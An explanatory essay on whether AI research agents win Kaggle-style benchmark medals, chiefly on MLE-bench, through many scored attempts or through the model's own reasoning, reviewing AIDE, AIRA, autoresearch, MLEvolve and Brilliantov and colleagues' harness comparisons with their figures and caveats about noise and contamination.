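# Do AI research agents get their results by search over attempts or by reasoning?

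## What counts as search and what counts as reasoning in a research agent

An AI research agent is a language model that does machine-learning experiments on its own. It writes code, runs it, reads the result and decides what to do next, often for a day at a stretch. Researchers test such agents mainly on past competitions from Kaggle, a website where data scientists compete to build the most accurate predictive model for a given dataset. In some test sets, the better agents now score high enough for a medal in more than half of the competitions. Researchers disagree about whether agents do well because they try many things and keep whichever scores best, or because they judge well what is worth trying.

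*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) includes excerpts from the logs of real runs. In one run, an agent built on the open-weight model GLM 5.2 entered a competition to pick out the words in a tweet that express a given sentiment. It had 24 hours and one A100 graphics processor (GPU). The agent wrote a script that trained DeBERTa, a much smaller language model, on the labelled tweets. To score the result, it split those tweets into five parts, trained on four, compared the predictions for the fifth with the true answers, and repeated this until each part had been held back once. The agent was already using pseudo-labelling, which means letting a trained model guess the answers for the unlabelled test tweets and adding the guesses to the training data. It then used a second round of guesses and trained for four passes over the data instead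 of three, and the score rose from 0.7199 to 0.7212. The score went up on four of the five parts and slightly down on the other. The agent registered the new predictions as its fifth submission.

The backbone is the language model inside the agent, here GLM 5.2. The harness (some papers write "scaffold") is the program around the model. In this run, it only passes the model's commands to the computer, keeps a register of submissions, reports how much time is left, and prompts the model to continue whenever it stops early. An attempt is a candidate solution that the agent writes, runs and scores. The 0.7212 is a validation score, which the agent can see and use to guide its work. The researchers compute the test score for the submission with the best validation score, using answers hidden from the agent, and the agent never sees the result.

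It is hard to credit the step from 0.7199 to 0.7212 to either side of the dispute. The agent tried a variation and kept it because the number went up, which is search. But it picked that variation out of countless possible ones, because it knew the trick and had one round of it behind it, and that is reasoning. (It also changed two things at once, the guessed labels and the number of passes, so the log cannot settle which of them earned the extra 0.0013, or whether the gain is noise.)

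### Two explanations for a better score

Search over attempts improves results because the agent runs more candidates and keeps the best, while reasoning improves them because the agent chooses each candidate better, using what the model already knows, an analysis of the data, or lessons from earlier runs. If each attempt is treated as a draw from a range of possible scores, more search means more draws, and the best score gradually rises even if the model learns nothing along the way. Better reasoning moves the whole range up, so even a single draw tends to be good.

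Search also requires picking the best attempt, and two common measures differ in whether the agent has to do this. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, whether or not the agent could tell which one. In best-of-k, the agent submits the attempt with the highest validation score and is graded on that attempt's test score. Brilliantov and colleagues report both "oracle" results, for the attempt that was in fact best, and "self-selected" results, for the one the agent chose. When their agent spent 24 hours on independent attempts, the best attempt beat 71.0% of human entries on average, and the chosen one beat 64.2%.

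An "attempt" in a pass@k figure can itself be a whole search. Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) introduced the benchmark MLE-bench and ran two OpenAI models on it inside AIDE, a harness that grows a tree of candidate scripts. GPT-4o needed six tries per competition to match the medal rate that o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length, reached with one (17.0% against 16.9%). These figures don't give a clean exchange rate between search and reasoning, because each try was a 24-hour run with up to 500 candidates, and the six-try figure assumes that someone knows afterwards which run succeeded.

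The two explanations mix in practice, because a reasoning model can carry out a search by itself. In a second log from Brilliantov and colleagues, the task was to identify individual whales from photographs of their tails. The agent saved 80 versions of its code and spent the first 17 settling on a design in which one network turns each photograph into a list of numbers, a lookup finds the most similar known whales, and a small classifier flags animals it has not seen before. The other 63 versions were patches to that design, such as a different image network, larger images or a retuned threshold. The agent carried out this search without a harness imposing it, and it had reasons for its patches. At one point it worked out that errors in spotting new whales explained the gap between its score of 0.663 and a possible 0.722, but it decided to improve the image network first.

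Even highly mechanical searches can involve reasoning. The MLEvolve harness uses a formula to choose which earlier candidate to extend. In one run, the task was to grade eye disease from retinal photographs. The model saw in the record of earlier candidates that training error was falling while validation error stayed high. It concluded that the network was memorising a small dataset and recommended techniques that make memorising harder.

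Reasoning also takes time that the agent could spend on search. Brilliantov and colleagues ran MLEvolve with the model DeepSeek V4 Flash on ten competitions, at maximum and at medium reasoning effort. At maximum effort it got through 18.5 candidates per run and won no medals. At medium effort it got through 62.8 and won medals in 25% of runs, with almost the same share of faulty candidates. The setting that an experimenter might label "more reasoning" therefore also involved far less search.

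The distinction matters most where computing power for experiments is scarce. Brilliantov and colleagues estimate that a 24-hour run with GLM 5.2 cost about $12 in model calls and between $24 and $85 in GPU time. If results come from search, an organisation with a fixed stock of GPUs can automate research only as fast as those GPUs can run attempts. If they come from reasoning, a better model gets more out of the same GPUs by choosing experiments more skilfully.

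### Three ways to tell them apart

The most common test changes only the search policy, the rule that decides which earlier attempt to work on next, and keeps the model, hardware and hours the same. Brilliantov and colleagues did this with four policies, ranging from always extending the latest attempt to starting afresh each time. *FML-bench* (2026) does the same with six published agents on 18 research tasks, running them all on shared infrastructure so that only their strategies differ. Each agent lost its own code editor and auxiliary parts in the process, so the results may understate how well the agents perform.

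If four policies score alike on this test, the way the harness directs the search matters little. The number of attempts could still matter a lot, since all four policies made many of them.

The opposite test is to change the model and keep the harness fixed. Chan and colleagues ran both tests in 2024. Their models are long out of date, but the results still show how the tests work and where they fail to separate search from reasoning.

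| Harness | Backbone | Runs with a valid submission | Medal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | o1-preview | 82.8% | 16.9% |
| AIDE | GPT-4o | 54.9% | 8.7% |
| AIDE | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 51.1% | 7.6% |
| AIDE | Llama 3.1 405B | 27.3% | 3.0% |
| OpenHands | GPT-4o | 52.0% | 4.4% |
| MLAB | GPT-4o | 44.3% | 0.8% |

The medal rate varied more than tenfold across harnesses running GPT-4o and more than fivefold across models running in AIDE. Neither comparison isolates the effect of search or reasoning. Agents in OpenHands and MLAB, which are general-purpose harnesses, tended to end their runs early, sometimes within minutes, while AIDE kept prompting for improvements until it reached the time limit or 500 candidates. Part of AIDE's lead therefore came from search, in the sense of making more attempts, and part came from avoiding failures such as MLAB filling the model's context with files thousands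 of lines long.

The model comparison has a leak of its own. o1-preview won almost twice as many medals as GPT-4o, but it also produced a valid submission about one and a half times as often. Among runs with a valid submission the medal rates were roughly 20% and 16%, a much smaller lead. Most of the stronger model's advantage lay in getting code to work at all, which is a skill of the model, though hardly what people mean by good judgment about experiments. (The split is rough, since the two models may have failed on different competitions.)

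The measured benefit of search can also depend on the backbone model, so a finding with one model may not carry over to another. *MARS* (2026), which presents a harness with its own search method, reports that the harness keeps a substantial lead over its baseline when the backbone is switched to Claude 4.6 Sonnet. Brilliantov and colleagues, however, find that MLEvolve outscores their plain agent with the small model Gemma 4 31B but loses to it with GLM 5.2 and with the stronger Kimi K3.

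The remaining test is to fix a target score and count the experiments each agent needs to reach it. This test comes closest to answering the question, because a model that chooses experiments better should need fewer of them in any harness. It is also the hardest to run on existing data, since most benchmarks fix the hours but not the number of attempts. The count also depends on what is treated as one experiment. The whale run had 80 saved versions of the code, but many were small patches, and a quick check on a sample of the data takes less compute than a full training run.

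### The benchmark behind most of the evidence

MLE-bench consists of 75 Kaggle competitions. Chan and colleagues, then at OpenAI, started from 5,673 completed competitions, dropped those run by the community, and screened the remaining 586 by hand. They rated 22 of the 75 as low complexity, meaning that an experienced engineer could produce a sensible solution in under two hours, not counting training time. Another 38 are medium (two to ten hours) and 15 are high. Kaggle often keeps its test answers private, so for many competitions the team made a new test set from part of the public training data.

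An agent earns a medal if its test score would have placed it high enough on the competition's final human leaderboard. Bronze requires a place in the top 40% in competitions with fewer than 250 teams, the top 100 in those with 250 to 999, and the top 10% in those with 1,000 or more. Silver and gold have stricter cutoffs. The headline figure, the medal rate, is the share of competitions in which the agent wins any medal. In the original setup, agents have 24 hours, one GPU, and a checker that confirms whether a submission file is valid but gives no score. They must therefore build their own validation score from the training data, and the quality of that score limits how well a search can work.

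Few papers run all 75 MLE-bench competitions. Many use the 22 low-complexity ones, known as MLE-bench Lite. Brilliantov and colleagues use 30 competitions, most of them of medium complexity, and *MARS* uses ten chosen at random from each complexity level for its test with Claude. *EurekAgent* (2026) reports a medal rate of 85.71% from one run on each of seven Lite competitions. That is six medals out of seven, so one more or one fewer would change the rate by 14 percentage points. *Praxist* (2026) covers all 75 but does not compare its results with the public leaderboard, because entries there follow different conventions for runs and averages.

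Contamination is the weakness that bears most directly on the question of search versus reasoning. The competitions and many winning solutions are public, and *AgentGA* (2026) points out that an agent's underlying model may have seen full solution code for such competitions in training. A model that remembers a winning solution will write an excellent first attempt, which looks just like judgment from the outside. Chan and colleagues found no sign of this in GPT-4o. Its scores did not rise with its familiarity with a competition's pages, and rewriting the descriptions to disguise their origin changed the medal rate only from 8.5% to 8.4%. Brilliantov and colleagues compared their agent's code with 1,350 public solutions and flagged none of 924,750 pairs as copied. These checks are decent evidence against copying, but they would probably miss a remembered idea in freshly written code, and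 the GPT-4o results don't cover newer models.

Harnesses can leak answers too. Some include tips from past competitions, and *Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems* (2026) warns that these tips may come from winning solutions to the same task being tested. The public MLE-bench leaderboard has paused new submissions, partly because of complaints that this is unfair. The benchmark also has bugs. Brilliantov and colleagues repaired four competitions in their set, three of which gave agents the test answers in some form and one of which left out data the agents needed. The maintainers know about these bugs but have delayed fixing them to avoid invalidating older entries.

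Scores are also noisy, and reducing the noise with repeated runs takes a lot of compute, since one pass over all 75 competitions uses 1,800 GPU-hours. The official repository, *mle bench*, recommends at least three runs per competition. Brilliantov and colleagues note that published work rarely goes beyond three and that reported margins can be smaller than the spread between runs. Their own best result with GLM 5.2, a medal rate of 62.5%, has a 95% interval from 58.3% to 66.7%, which reflects only the variation between repeated runs on the same 30 competitions. A lead of three or four points between two papers that use different backbones and subsets is therefore weak evidence for anything. Comparisons within one paper, where the model, hours and hardware stay fixed, deserve much more weight.

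## The case that results come from many scored attempts

The first agents to do well at machine-learning engineering were search programs that called a language model for candidate solutions. *AIDE* (Jiang, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) describes the engineer's work as trial and error, and presents its agent as a way to organise the trials and turn more computing power into better scores. On this view, nobody has to know beforehand which candidates will work, and the model only has to produce good ones some of the time. A bad candidate wastes the time it takes to run, but its low score shows that it failed, and the agent moves on to another.

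### Autoresearch, the simplest loop

The simplest such agent is autoresearch, which Karpathy (2026) released in March. The agent edits the code that trains a small language model, then trains the model for five minutes. It keeps the edit if the result improves, discards it if not, and then tries another. The user writes instructions in a text file, leaves the program running overnight and reads the log in the morning.

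Every run gets five minutes, whatever the agent has changed, which allows about 12 experiments an hour and roughly 100 a night. The score is validation bits per byte, the average number of bits the trained model needs to encode each byte of text it did not train on (fewer is better). The website Garry's List points out that this measure doesn't depend on the model's vocabulary size, so the agent can change the architecture and still get a fair comparison.

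Karpathy ran the loop for about two days on nanochat, his open-source project for training small language models. Fortune (2026) reports that the agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that shortened training. According to gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026), the gains added up and carried over from the 12-layer model where the agent found them to a 24-layer model. On the larger model, they cut the training time needed to match OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

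The agent discarded about 97% of what it tried, which fits the idea that its results come mostly from scoring many attempts. But random edits to a training script would mostly crash it or make it worse, so finding 20 gains that add up, in code an expert had already tuned, takes some knowledge of how to train neural networks. The agent can also use other people's ideas. In a second round, Karpathy told it to look for some in modded-nanogpt, a community project on fast training. The time fell again, to 1.65 hours, partly through tuning and partly through architecture changes.

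Willison (2026) describes how Tobias Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, used a variant of this loop on Liquid, the company's template software, and got code that ran 53% faster. The AI company Prime Intellect used the same kind of loop at a much larger scale. It had two agents compete to reach a target validation loss in as few training steps as possible, while changing little besides the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the model's weights), its schedule and the starting weights. The agents made about 10,000 runs and used about 14,000 hours on H200 GPUs. Their best result was 2,930 steps, 2% fewer than the human record of 2,990. Prime Intellect found the agents very good at sweeping through settings and combining known methods, which are the parts of research that most resemble search.

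These results are success stories more than experiments. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, classifies the nanochat speedups as anecdotes, along with AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for evolving code. From a single run of 700 trials, we can't tell how many trials a better or worse model would have needed to find the same 20 changes.

### AIDE and its tree of scripts

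Autoresearch keeps one current version of the code. AIDE, which the company Weco AI first presented in April 2024, keeps every script it has written in a tree, where each new script branches from the one it modifies.

Jiang and colleagues treat the task as an optimisation problem in which the aim is to find, among all possible scripts, the one with the highest validation score. The score depends only on the script, not on how the agent arrived at it, so the harness can run and compare scripts one at a time. Many general-purpose agents put the whole history of the run into the model's prompt and use the model's output to determine the next step, whereas AIDE uses a few lines of ordinary code to determine it.

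In each round of AIDE, a fixed rule picks an earlier script, the model writes a new one from it, and the harness runs the new script and adds it and its score to the tree. When the budget runs out, AIDE returns the highest-scoring script.

The model answers three kinds of request, which Toledo and colleagues at Meta later called operators. For *Draft*, it must write a short plan and a complete Python program that carries it out. For *Debug*, it is given a broken script with its error messages and must repair it without changing the approach. For *Improve*, it must make exactly one change to a working script, such as a different optimiser, so that the cause of any change in the score is clear. The model also sees a small preview of the data and a summary of earlier attempts with their scores, which keeps the prompt short however long the run gets.

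To choose among these requests, AIDE first drafts scripts until it has a set number of initial attempts. After that, if the tree contains a broken script with repair attempts left, AIDE debugs it. Otherwise, it improves the working script with the highest score, which makes the search "greedy".

Suppose the task is to identify a plant's species from a photograph of its leaf, the score is accuracy, and the rule requires three drafts. The scores in this table are invented.

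| Script | Made from | Operator | What the model writes | Accuracy (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | nothing | Draft | Decision trees that use measurements of each leaf | 0.81 |
| 2 | nothing | Draft | A small image network | crashes |
| 3 | nothing | Draft | A lookup of the most similar known leaf | 0.76 |
| 4 | 2 | Debug | The same network with a mismatch in image sizes corrected | 0.84 |
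| 5 | 4 | Improve | Script 4 plus rotated copies of the photographs | 0.87 |
| 6 | 5 | Improve | Script 5 with a different optimiser | 0.86 |

After script 3, the quota of drafts is full, so the rule selects script 2, which is broken, for repair. The repaired version, script 4, is now the best in the tree, so the next improvement starts from it and produces script 5, which scores higher. Script 6 scores slightly lower than script 5, so a seventh script would start from script 5 again. If time runs out first, AIDE submits script 5. The model wrote every script in the table, but the rule determined which one it worked on next.

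The agent will return to scripts 1 and 3 only if it finds nothing better elsewhere, and here it already has. If one more leaf measurement would have raised script 1 from 0.81 to 0.90, the agent would never find out. Search trees are larger in practice. *Illuminating LLM Coding Agents* (2025) gives AIDE 30 scripts per run.

Jiang and colleagues first tried AIDE on 16 Kaggle competitions with tabular data. Running GPT-4 Turbo, it beat 51% of human entrants on average. With the same model, a person working with ChatGPT beat 41%, and AutoGPT, a general-purpose agent, beat 32%. H2O AutoML, which beat 35%, also searches over scored attempts, but it chooses them from a fixed set of model types and settings, without a language model. Its lower score than AIDE's suggests that search needs good candidates, though H2O had only ten minutes per competition.

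The best evidence for the search view is a comparison on MLE-bench Lite, where o1-preview won medals in 7.6% of runs on its own and in 36.4% inside AIDE. Part of the gain came from getting code to run at all, since the share of valid submissions rose from 63.6% to 92.4%. But if the same share of valid submissions had won medals, the medal rate would have risen to only about 11%. The model was the same, so the rest of the gain must come from what AIDE added. AIDE mainly added repeated scored attempts, though its short prompts and its rule of making one change at a time may also have contributed.

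METR tested the same pairing on RE-Bench, a set of seven AI research tasks that human experts also attempted. According to Jiang and colleagues, AIDE led the experts at six hours because it could write and test solutions much faster. With more time, the experts caught up. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to the greedy rule, which can keep AIDE improving a mediocre approach. On one task, building an agent that solves programming problems in Rust, AIDE kept making small patches when it needed a new strategy.

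### Three ways to steer the search

If AIDE's greedy search policy limits its results, a better policy should improve them. Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*. They describe a research agent as a set of operators plus a search policy, so AIDE is its own operators combined with a greedy policy. This let them change one part while keeping the other fixed. They call the agents they built this way AIRA.

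One alternative policy is Monte Carlo tree search, a method that spends some of its effort on branches that don't currently look best. It starts at the root of the tree and at every fork follows the branch v with the highest value of

UCT(v) = Q(v) + c × √( ln N(u) / N(v) )

UCT stands for "upper confidence bounds for trees". Q(v) is the average score of everything tried so far in branch v, N(v) is the number of scripts tried there, and N(u) is the number tried across all branches from the same fork u. The first term favours branches that have done well. The second is a bonus for neglected branches, which shrinks as a branch gets more attempts and slowly grows while the agent works elsewhere. The constant c sets the size of the bonus, and at zero the search simply follows the best average. (Toledo and colleagues also add a tiny number to N(v), so that the formula never divides by zero.)

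When the search reaches the end of a branch, it applies an operator five times to make five new scripts, repairs any that crash, and updates the averages back to the root. In board games, this kind of search often estimates the value of a position by playing out simulated games. Here it uses the validation score instead.

The invented leaf example shows the trade-off. Toledo and colleagues rescale real scores so that the worst counts as 0 and the best as 1. Doing the same here, with 0.76 as the worst accuracy and 0.87 as the best, gives script 1 a score of 0.455 and the three working scripts in the image-network branch an average of 0.879. With c at 0.75, script 1 gets 0.455 + 0.951 = 1.406 and the network branch gets 0.879 + 0.549 = 1.428, so the search stays with the network. If it adds one more script there that also has an accuracy of 0.86, the network branch falls to 1.388 and script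 1 rises to 1.458. The search then returns to the decision trees that the greedy rule had abandoned. With c at 0.25, the researchers' usual setting, the same switch would take dozens more attempts of that quality.

The third policy is evolutionary. It keeps a fixed-size population of scripts and picks parents with probability proportional to their scores. If the five working leaf scripts formed the population, it would pick script 1 about 15% of the time. The agent then either improves a single parent or uses an operator called *crossover*, which asks the model to merge two scripts, for example by feeding the leaf measurements into the image network. The new scripts replace the lowest-scoring ones.

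### What made the difference in AIRA

Toledo and colleagues ran their agents on MLE-bench Lite, with 24 hours and one H200 GPU per run. The agents mainly used DeepSeek R1, an open-weight reasoning model, and attempted each competition 20 times with it.

With AIDE's operators, the medal rate hardly changed with the search policy, whether it was Monte Carlo search with the exploration constant c at 0, 0.25 or 0.75, or evolutionary search. Removing the summary of earlier attempts also made almost no difference. *FML-bench* later found, similarly, that a simple greedy agent nearly matched the best tree-search agent.

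The researchers then rewrote the operators. The new prompts call for simple solutions first and more ambitious ones once a script has several descendants. When the model drafts or improves a script, its prompt includes only the other attempts made from the same starting point, to encourage it to try something different. When it debugs, the prompt includes the whole chain of earlier repairs, to keep it from undoing a fix and then making it again. The prompts also include an instruction for reasoning models to think before they answer. With the new operators, the model wrote about twice as much text per request.

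These changes to the operators raised the medal rate from 39.8% to 45.5% under the old policy, greedy search. Switching to Monte Carlo search raised it to about 47%, so nearly six of the roughly seven points came with the operators. The headline result, for the best pairing of policy and operators, is a rise from 39.6% to 47.7%. (The paper gives the baseline as both 39.6% and 39.8%.) The extra point or two from Monte Carlo search is small for such a noisy benchmark, and with R1 the greedy agent won the most gold medals.

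This result is a problem for the view that search explains the agents' results. An operator is a request to the model, so a better operator improves each proposal. Half of what Toledo and colleagues changed was how much the model reasons and what information it has while reasoning. *ScienceFlow* (2026) also takes the result to mean that the operators are a key bottleneck. Several harnesses it surveys are designed to improve the information the model has when it writes. ML-Master gives it lessons from neighbouring attempts, and MLE-STAR begins with a web search because models tend to fall back on familiar, outdated methods.

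A defender of search can answer that every policy in the experiment still made scored attempts for 24 hours and submitted the one with the best validation score. The experiment compared ways of directing those attempts, so a tie between the policies is weak evidence of how an agent would do with only one attempt. Toledo and colleagues themselves argue that extra computing power helps only when no other part of the agent is a bottleneck, and AIDE's operators limited what the search could do.

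Their longer runs support this answer. When they extended the runs from 24 to 90 hours, AIDE levelled off, while the agents with the new operators kept improving for much longer. The greedy one of these peaked at about 53%, six points above the best result at 24 hours, and only the amount of search had changed. Both AIRA agents then got worse, because they had begun to pick scripts that scored well only on validation.

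The defender's answer is correct but limited. AIRA is evidence against the idea that a clever policy makes these agents good, but not against the simpler claim that their results come from many scored attempts. That claim rests mostly on the rise from 7.6% to 36.4% when o1-preview worked inside AIDE. It doesn't follow that attempts matter more than the model's thinking, because the new operators brought more of that thinking into every attempt.

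Some of the largest gains in the AIRA work came from changes other than the new operators and search policies. When Toledo and colleagues ran AIDE with o1-preview in their own software and hardware environment, its medal rate was 45.9%, up from 35.2% in earlier tests. That increase was larger than the combined gain from the new operators and policies. Their highest score on MLE-bench Lite, 55.0%, came from the greedy policy with OpenAI's o3 as the underlying model. They attribute the last 7.3 points to a higher reasoning effort and to engineering fixes such as a faster file system, but don't say how much each contributed.

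## The case that results come from the model

AIDE and its early successors were built when language models could only return text, so a separate program had to run the model's script, look at the data and decide what to request next. Developers now train models to work at a computer's command line, where they edit files, run code and debug it over long sessions. Brilliantov and colleagues tested how much the older kind of program still helps such a model. They kept the model, hardware and hours the same and changed the software around the model one layer at a time, from a single reply up to a team of agents. They conclude that almost all of the gain comes from the model and from giving it a computer to work on, and almost none from the search programs built around it.

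### From one script to a 24-hour session

In the simplest setup, Chat, the model receives the task description with a summary of the data files and replies with a complete script. The harness runs the script. If it fails, the harness returns the error output and the model writes a corrected version, until a script produces a valid submission or six hours have passed.

In the next setup, Oneshot, the model again has six hours, but it works in a coding session where it can run commands through a shell. It can open the data files and test its code on small samples, but its instructions allow only one successful full training run. At the end it must leave a validation score and a written description of the design, which a later session can use.

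Moving from Chat to Oneshot improved results more than any other change in the study, though the paper plots this gain without giving figures. GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3 improved greatly, and even the small Gemma 4 31B did better. The shell made almost no difference for the preview versions of the DeepSeek V4 models but clearly helped the final versions. The researchers attribute this to the final versions' extra training in coding-agent work. They hypothesize that such training now supplies what harness designers used to add by hand.

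The shell improves results because it lets the model look at the data and catch mistakes before its full run. The model gets only one full run, so the gain can't come from scoring many finished candidates. Catching mistakes early depends mostly on the model's own skill, though the small tests are also trial and error.

To fill a whole day, the researchers chained Oneshot sessions for 24 hours. A new session either starts from nothing or receives the code and written description of an earlier one, with instructions to refine that design or abandon it. They compared four search policies:

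- *Chain* always continues from the latest session.
- *Greedy* continues from the session with the best validation score.
- *UCB1* chooses by an upper-confidence rule, as AIRA's Monte Carlo search does.
- *Best-of-N* passes nothing on, so every attempt is independent.

Malena, the plain agent that produced the tweet and whale logs, has no search policy. It runs in a single session for the full 24 hours, and the model decides how many designs to try, when to train and what to submit.

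The table gives results with GLM 5.2 on 29 competitions. The medal rates for the four policies follow from Malena's rate and the differences the researchers report.

| Setup | Medal rate | Human entries beaten (self-selected) | Human entries beaten (oracle) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Oneshot attempt, up to 6 hours | 36.8% | 55.2% | only one submission |
| Best-of-N, 24 hours | 47.5% | 64.2% | 71.0% |
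| Chain, 24 hours | 51.7% | 64.7% | 66.9% |
| Greedy, 24 hours | 52.8% | 66.2% | 69.0% |
| UCB1, 24 hours | 52.8% | 66.9% | 70.9% |
| Malena, 24 hours | 59.4% | 69.3% | 71.2% |

No search policy differed significantly from another. The largest gap in human entries beaten was UCB1's lead of 2.71 points over Best-of-N, with a 95% interval from −1.44 to 6.60, so a useful advantage is still possible. The largest gap in medal rate was 5.3 points, and its interval also included zero. The experiment is good evidence against a large benefit from choosing the right policy, but it could easily have missed a small one, such as the point or two that Toledo and colleagues credited to Monte Carlo search.

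Malena won significantly more medals than each of the four policies. It led Best-of-N by 11.9 points (interval 5.6 to 18.6) and both Greedy and UCB1 by 6.6 points, though the intervals for those two barely exclude zero. It did not beat significantly more human entries than Greedy or UCB1 did.

The oracle column makes this result harder to interpret. Best-of-N and Malena score almost the same there, so by this measure a day of unconnected attempts produced solutions about as good as a day of continuous work. Malena's lead came from choosing better among its submissions, possibly because it scored them all on the same held-out data. The result supports the plain session as a practical method, but it doesn't show that a model finds better solutions by remembering its earlier experiments than by starting afresh each time.

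In the first row, a single Oneshot attempt won medals at about three-fifths of Malena's rate, with one full training run and at most a quarter of the time. The model's knowledge and skill at using a computer can account for that much without any selection among finished candidates. The remaining 22.6 points of Malena's rate came with more time and more attempts.

Malena's lead also depends on a small part of its harness, a tool that reports the remaining time and the state of the hardware. Without this tool and the tools for running jobs in the background, its medal rate fell from 59.4% to 50.6%, no better than Greedy or UCB1. Removing only the job tools did not lower the rate, so the drop probably came from losing the time reports. Yet when the harness reported the time automatically, in short messages at 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% of the run, the medal rate fell to 48.9%. The researchers suspect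 that the messages distracted the model. Removing both sets of tools and adding the automatic messages each changed the medal rate more than any switch between search policies did.

The researchers then tested adding more agents on 14 competitions that were neither too easy for Gemma 4 31B nor too hard for Kimi K3. Malena alone won medals in 55.7% of runs. The rate was 45.2% when it was encouraged to delegate work to subagents and 52.4% when three copies ran in parallel, but neither change was significant. When the three copies could also message each other, the rate dropped significantly, to 33.3%. The three copies shared one machine and one GPU, so the experiment provides little evidence about teams in which each agent has its own hardware.

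### The plain session against published harnesses

Brilliantov and colleagues had built the simplest version of each layer, and a complete harness might do better than its parts, so they also ran four published harnesses. Arbor keeps a tree of ideas, and a coordinator picks some for other agents to test. AiScientist is a single conversation that can call subagents and keeps written logs of its code and experiments. ScienceFlow runs several workers in parallel, and MLEvolve searches a tree of scripts. Each had 24 hours and one A100 GPU on 30 competitions, including the four that the researchers had repaired. The table gives self-selected medal rates, with a dash where the study has no result.

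| Backbone | Malena | Arbor | AiScientist | MLEvolve | ScienceFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 60.0% | 60.0% | 52.2% | 50.0% | – |
| GLM 5.2 | 62.5% | 45.8% | 47.1% | 39.2% | 24.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 44.4% | 50.0% | 45.6% | 26.7% | 34.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 17.8% | – | 20.0% | 22.2% | – |

The clearest result is with GLM 5.2, where Malena led AiScientist, the next best, by 15.4 points (interval 8.7 to 21.9). Malena had no such lead with the other models. With Kimi K3, Malena and Arbor tied on medals, though the share of human entries beaten was 4.3 points higher for Malena (interval 1.5 to 7.1). With DeepSeek V4 Flash, Arbor was 5.6 points ahead on medals, which is within the noise. Across the three stronger models, no published harness did significantly better than one long session.

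The extra machinery in these harnesses wasn't worth adding, but this doesn't mean that the harness hardly matters or that results come only from the model. Changing the model inside Malena raised its medal rate by 45 points, from 17.8% to 62.5%, while changing the harness around GLM 5.2 raised the rate by 38 points, from 24.4% to 62.5%. With a poor harness, then, a good model can miss most of the medals it could otherwise win. Malena also isn't minimal in every respect. It sends its whole growing history back to the model at every turn, so its model calls with GLM 5.2 cost about six times as much as AiScientist's.

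With Gemma 4 31B, the weakest model, the tree search MLEvolve did better than Malena. Its 4.4-point lead in medals wasn't significant, but MLEvolve beat 42.9% of human entries and Malena beat 32.4%, a difference of 10.5 points (interval 6.4 to 14.7).

The design of *MLEvolve* (Du, Yan and colleagues, 2026) suggests why a weak model might need the harness. Its search starts broadly, using an upper-confidence rule, and gradually switches to picking from the best few scripts found anywhere. When a branch stops improving, the harness has the model review what worked and failed there, and later shows it strong scripts from other branches. If the whole search stalls, the model combines ideas from several branches into a new starting point. The harness also has a small library of recommended models for each kind of task, with notes on how to use them, because a language model's own knowledge often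 falls short on specialised problems.

A strong model may be able to choose a suitable image network and detect that an approach has stalled without help. On this reading, MLEvolve supplies judgment that Gemma lacks and GLM 5.2 already has. Brilliantov and colleagues favour this kind of explanation, but they didn't test MLEvolve's parts separately. They suggest that Gemma's trouble with long sessions could also come from its limit of 256,000 tokens (word fragments), which forces the harness to summarise the history of the run and lose details.

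Uneven tuning could distort all these comparisons, because Malena is the researchers' own system. They repaired faults that kept MLEvolve and ScienceFlow from working properly with GLM 5.2, and they tried other settings for three of the four harnesses. Only switching MLEvolve with DeepSeek V4 Flash to medium reasoning effort made a clear difference, so other harnesses might also have better settings that nobody tried. The researchers also tested variants of Malena on 29 of the 30 competitions in the final comparison, so its setup may suit them unusually well. Du and colleagues report a 65.3% medal rate for MLEvolve in only 12 hours. They used a different mix of competitions, so their figure doesn't contradict the 39.2% and 50.0% in the table, but it is a reason not to treat those rates as MLEvolve's limit.

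Statistical power is also limited, because the 24-hour setups had only three or four runs per competition. The researchers think the evidence supports the claim that Malena is no worse than the others more strongly than it supports any estimate of how much better Malena is.

If GLM 5.2 had seen winning solutions in training, every harness that used it could benefit, so the comparison between harnesses might still be fair. But remembered solutions would reduce the need for search, so the experiment would understate the value of search on new problems. The researchers checked for this contamination by comparing the agent's code with public solutions. They also argue that a model working from memory should do about as well in Chat as in a coding session, which it didn't. This second argument is weaker than it looks, because a model can remember the winning idea and still need a shell to get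 it working.

NatureBench, a benchmark based on papers from journals in the *Nature* family, is a better check. The agent must beat a paper's published result by a set margin, and it has no public collection of solutions to copy, though the papers are public. Brilliantov and colleagues ran 40 tasks with a limit of eight hours.

| Backbone | Malena | AiScientist | MLEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.2 | 21.7% (15.0–27.5) | 17.5% (12.5–22.5) | 10.8% (7.5–15.0) |
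| Kimi K3 | 26.7% (20.0–32.5) | 27.1% (20.0–35.0) | 11.7% (7.5–15.0) |

Malena and AiScientist have scores too close to rank, and MLEvolve is well behind both. Part of this gap may come from how runs are scored. An agent can request its real score any number of times, and the best one counts. MLEvolve made a median of 8 requests per run, compared with 16 for Malena and 18 for AiScientist, so it had fewer chances at a lucky result.

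### Search inside the session

If no outside program directs the search, the model may be doing the searching itself. The logs support this objection. Brilliantov and colleagues took snapshots of the agents' code in ten competitions and had GLM 5.2 label the techniques in each snapshot. Malena typically settled on one general design and spent the rest of the run testing changes to it, as in the whale competition. The researchers compare this to a hyperparameter search, which looks for the best settings for a training run, except that the agent varies pieces of code instead of numbers.

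Sometimes the search was literal. In the competition to grade eye disease, Malena with GLM 5.2 trained several models in successive rounds and at different image sizes. It then wrote a program that tried up to 324 combinations of these models, scored each on held-out data, and kept the best. After that, it compared seven candidates for the final ensemble (the set of models whose predictions it would combine).

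One argument for crediting the model is that choosing what to search over takes judgment. Malena decided which part of a design to change, and it reused trained models and data-handling code that a fresh attempt would have had to rebuild. Early in a run, it divided its effort fairly evenly among data preparation, model design and training, but towards the end it worked increasingly on ensembles and on adjusting final predictions. MLEvolve's mix of techniques, by contrast, hardly changed after the first tenth of the run. In a separate test with a preview version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, agents with different time limits had reached different scores by the same hour, which suggests that they adapted their work to the deadline.

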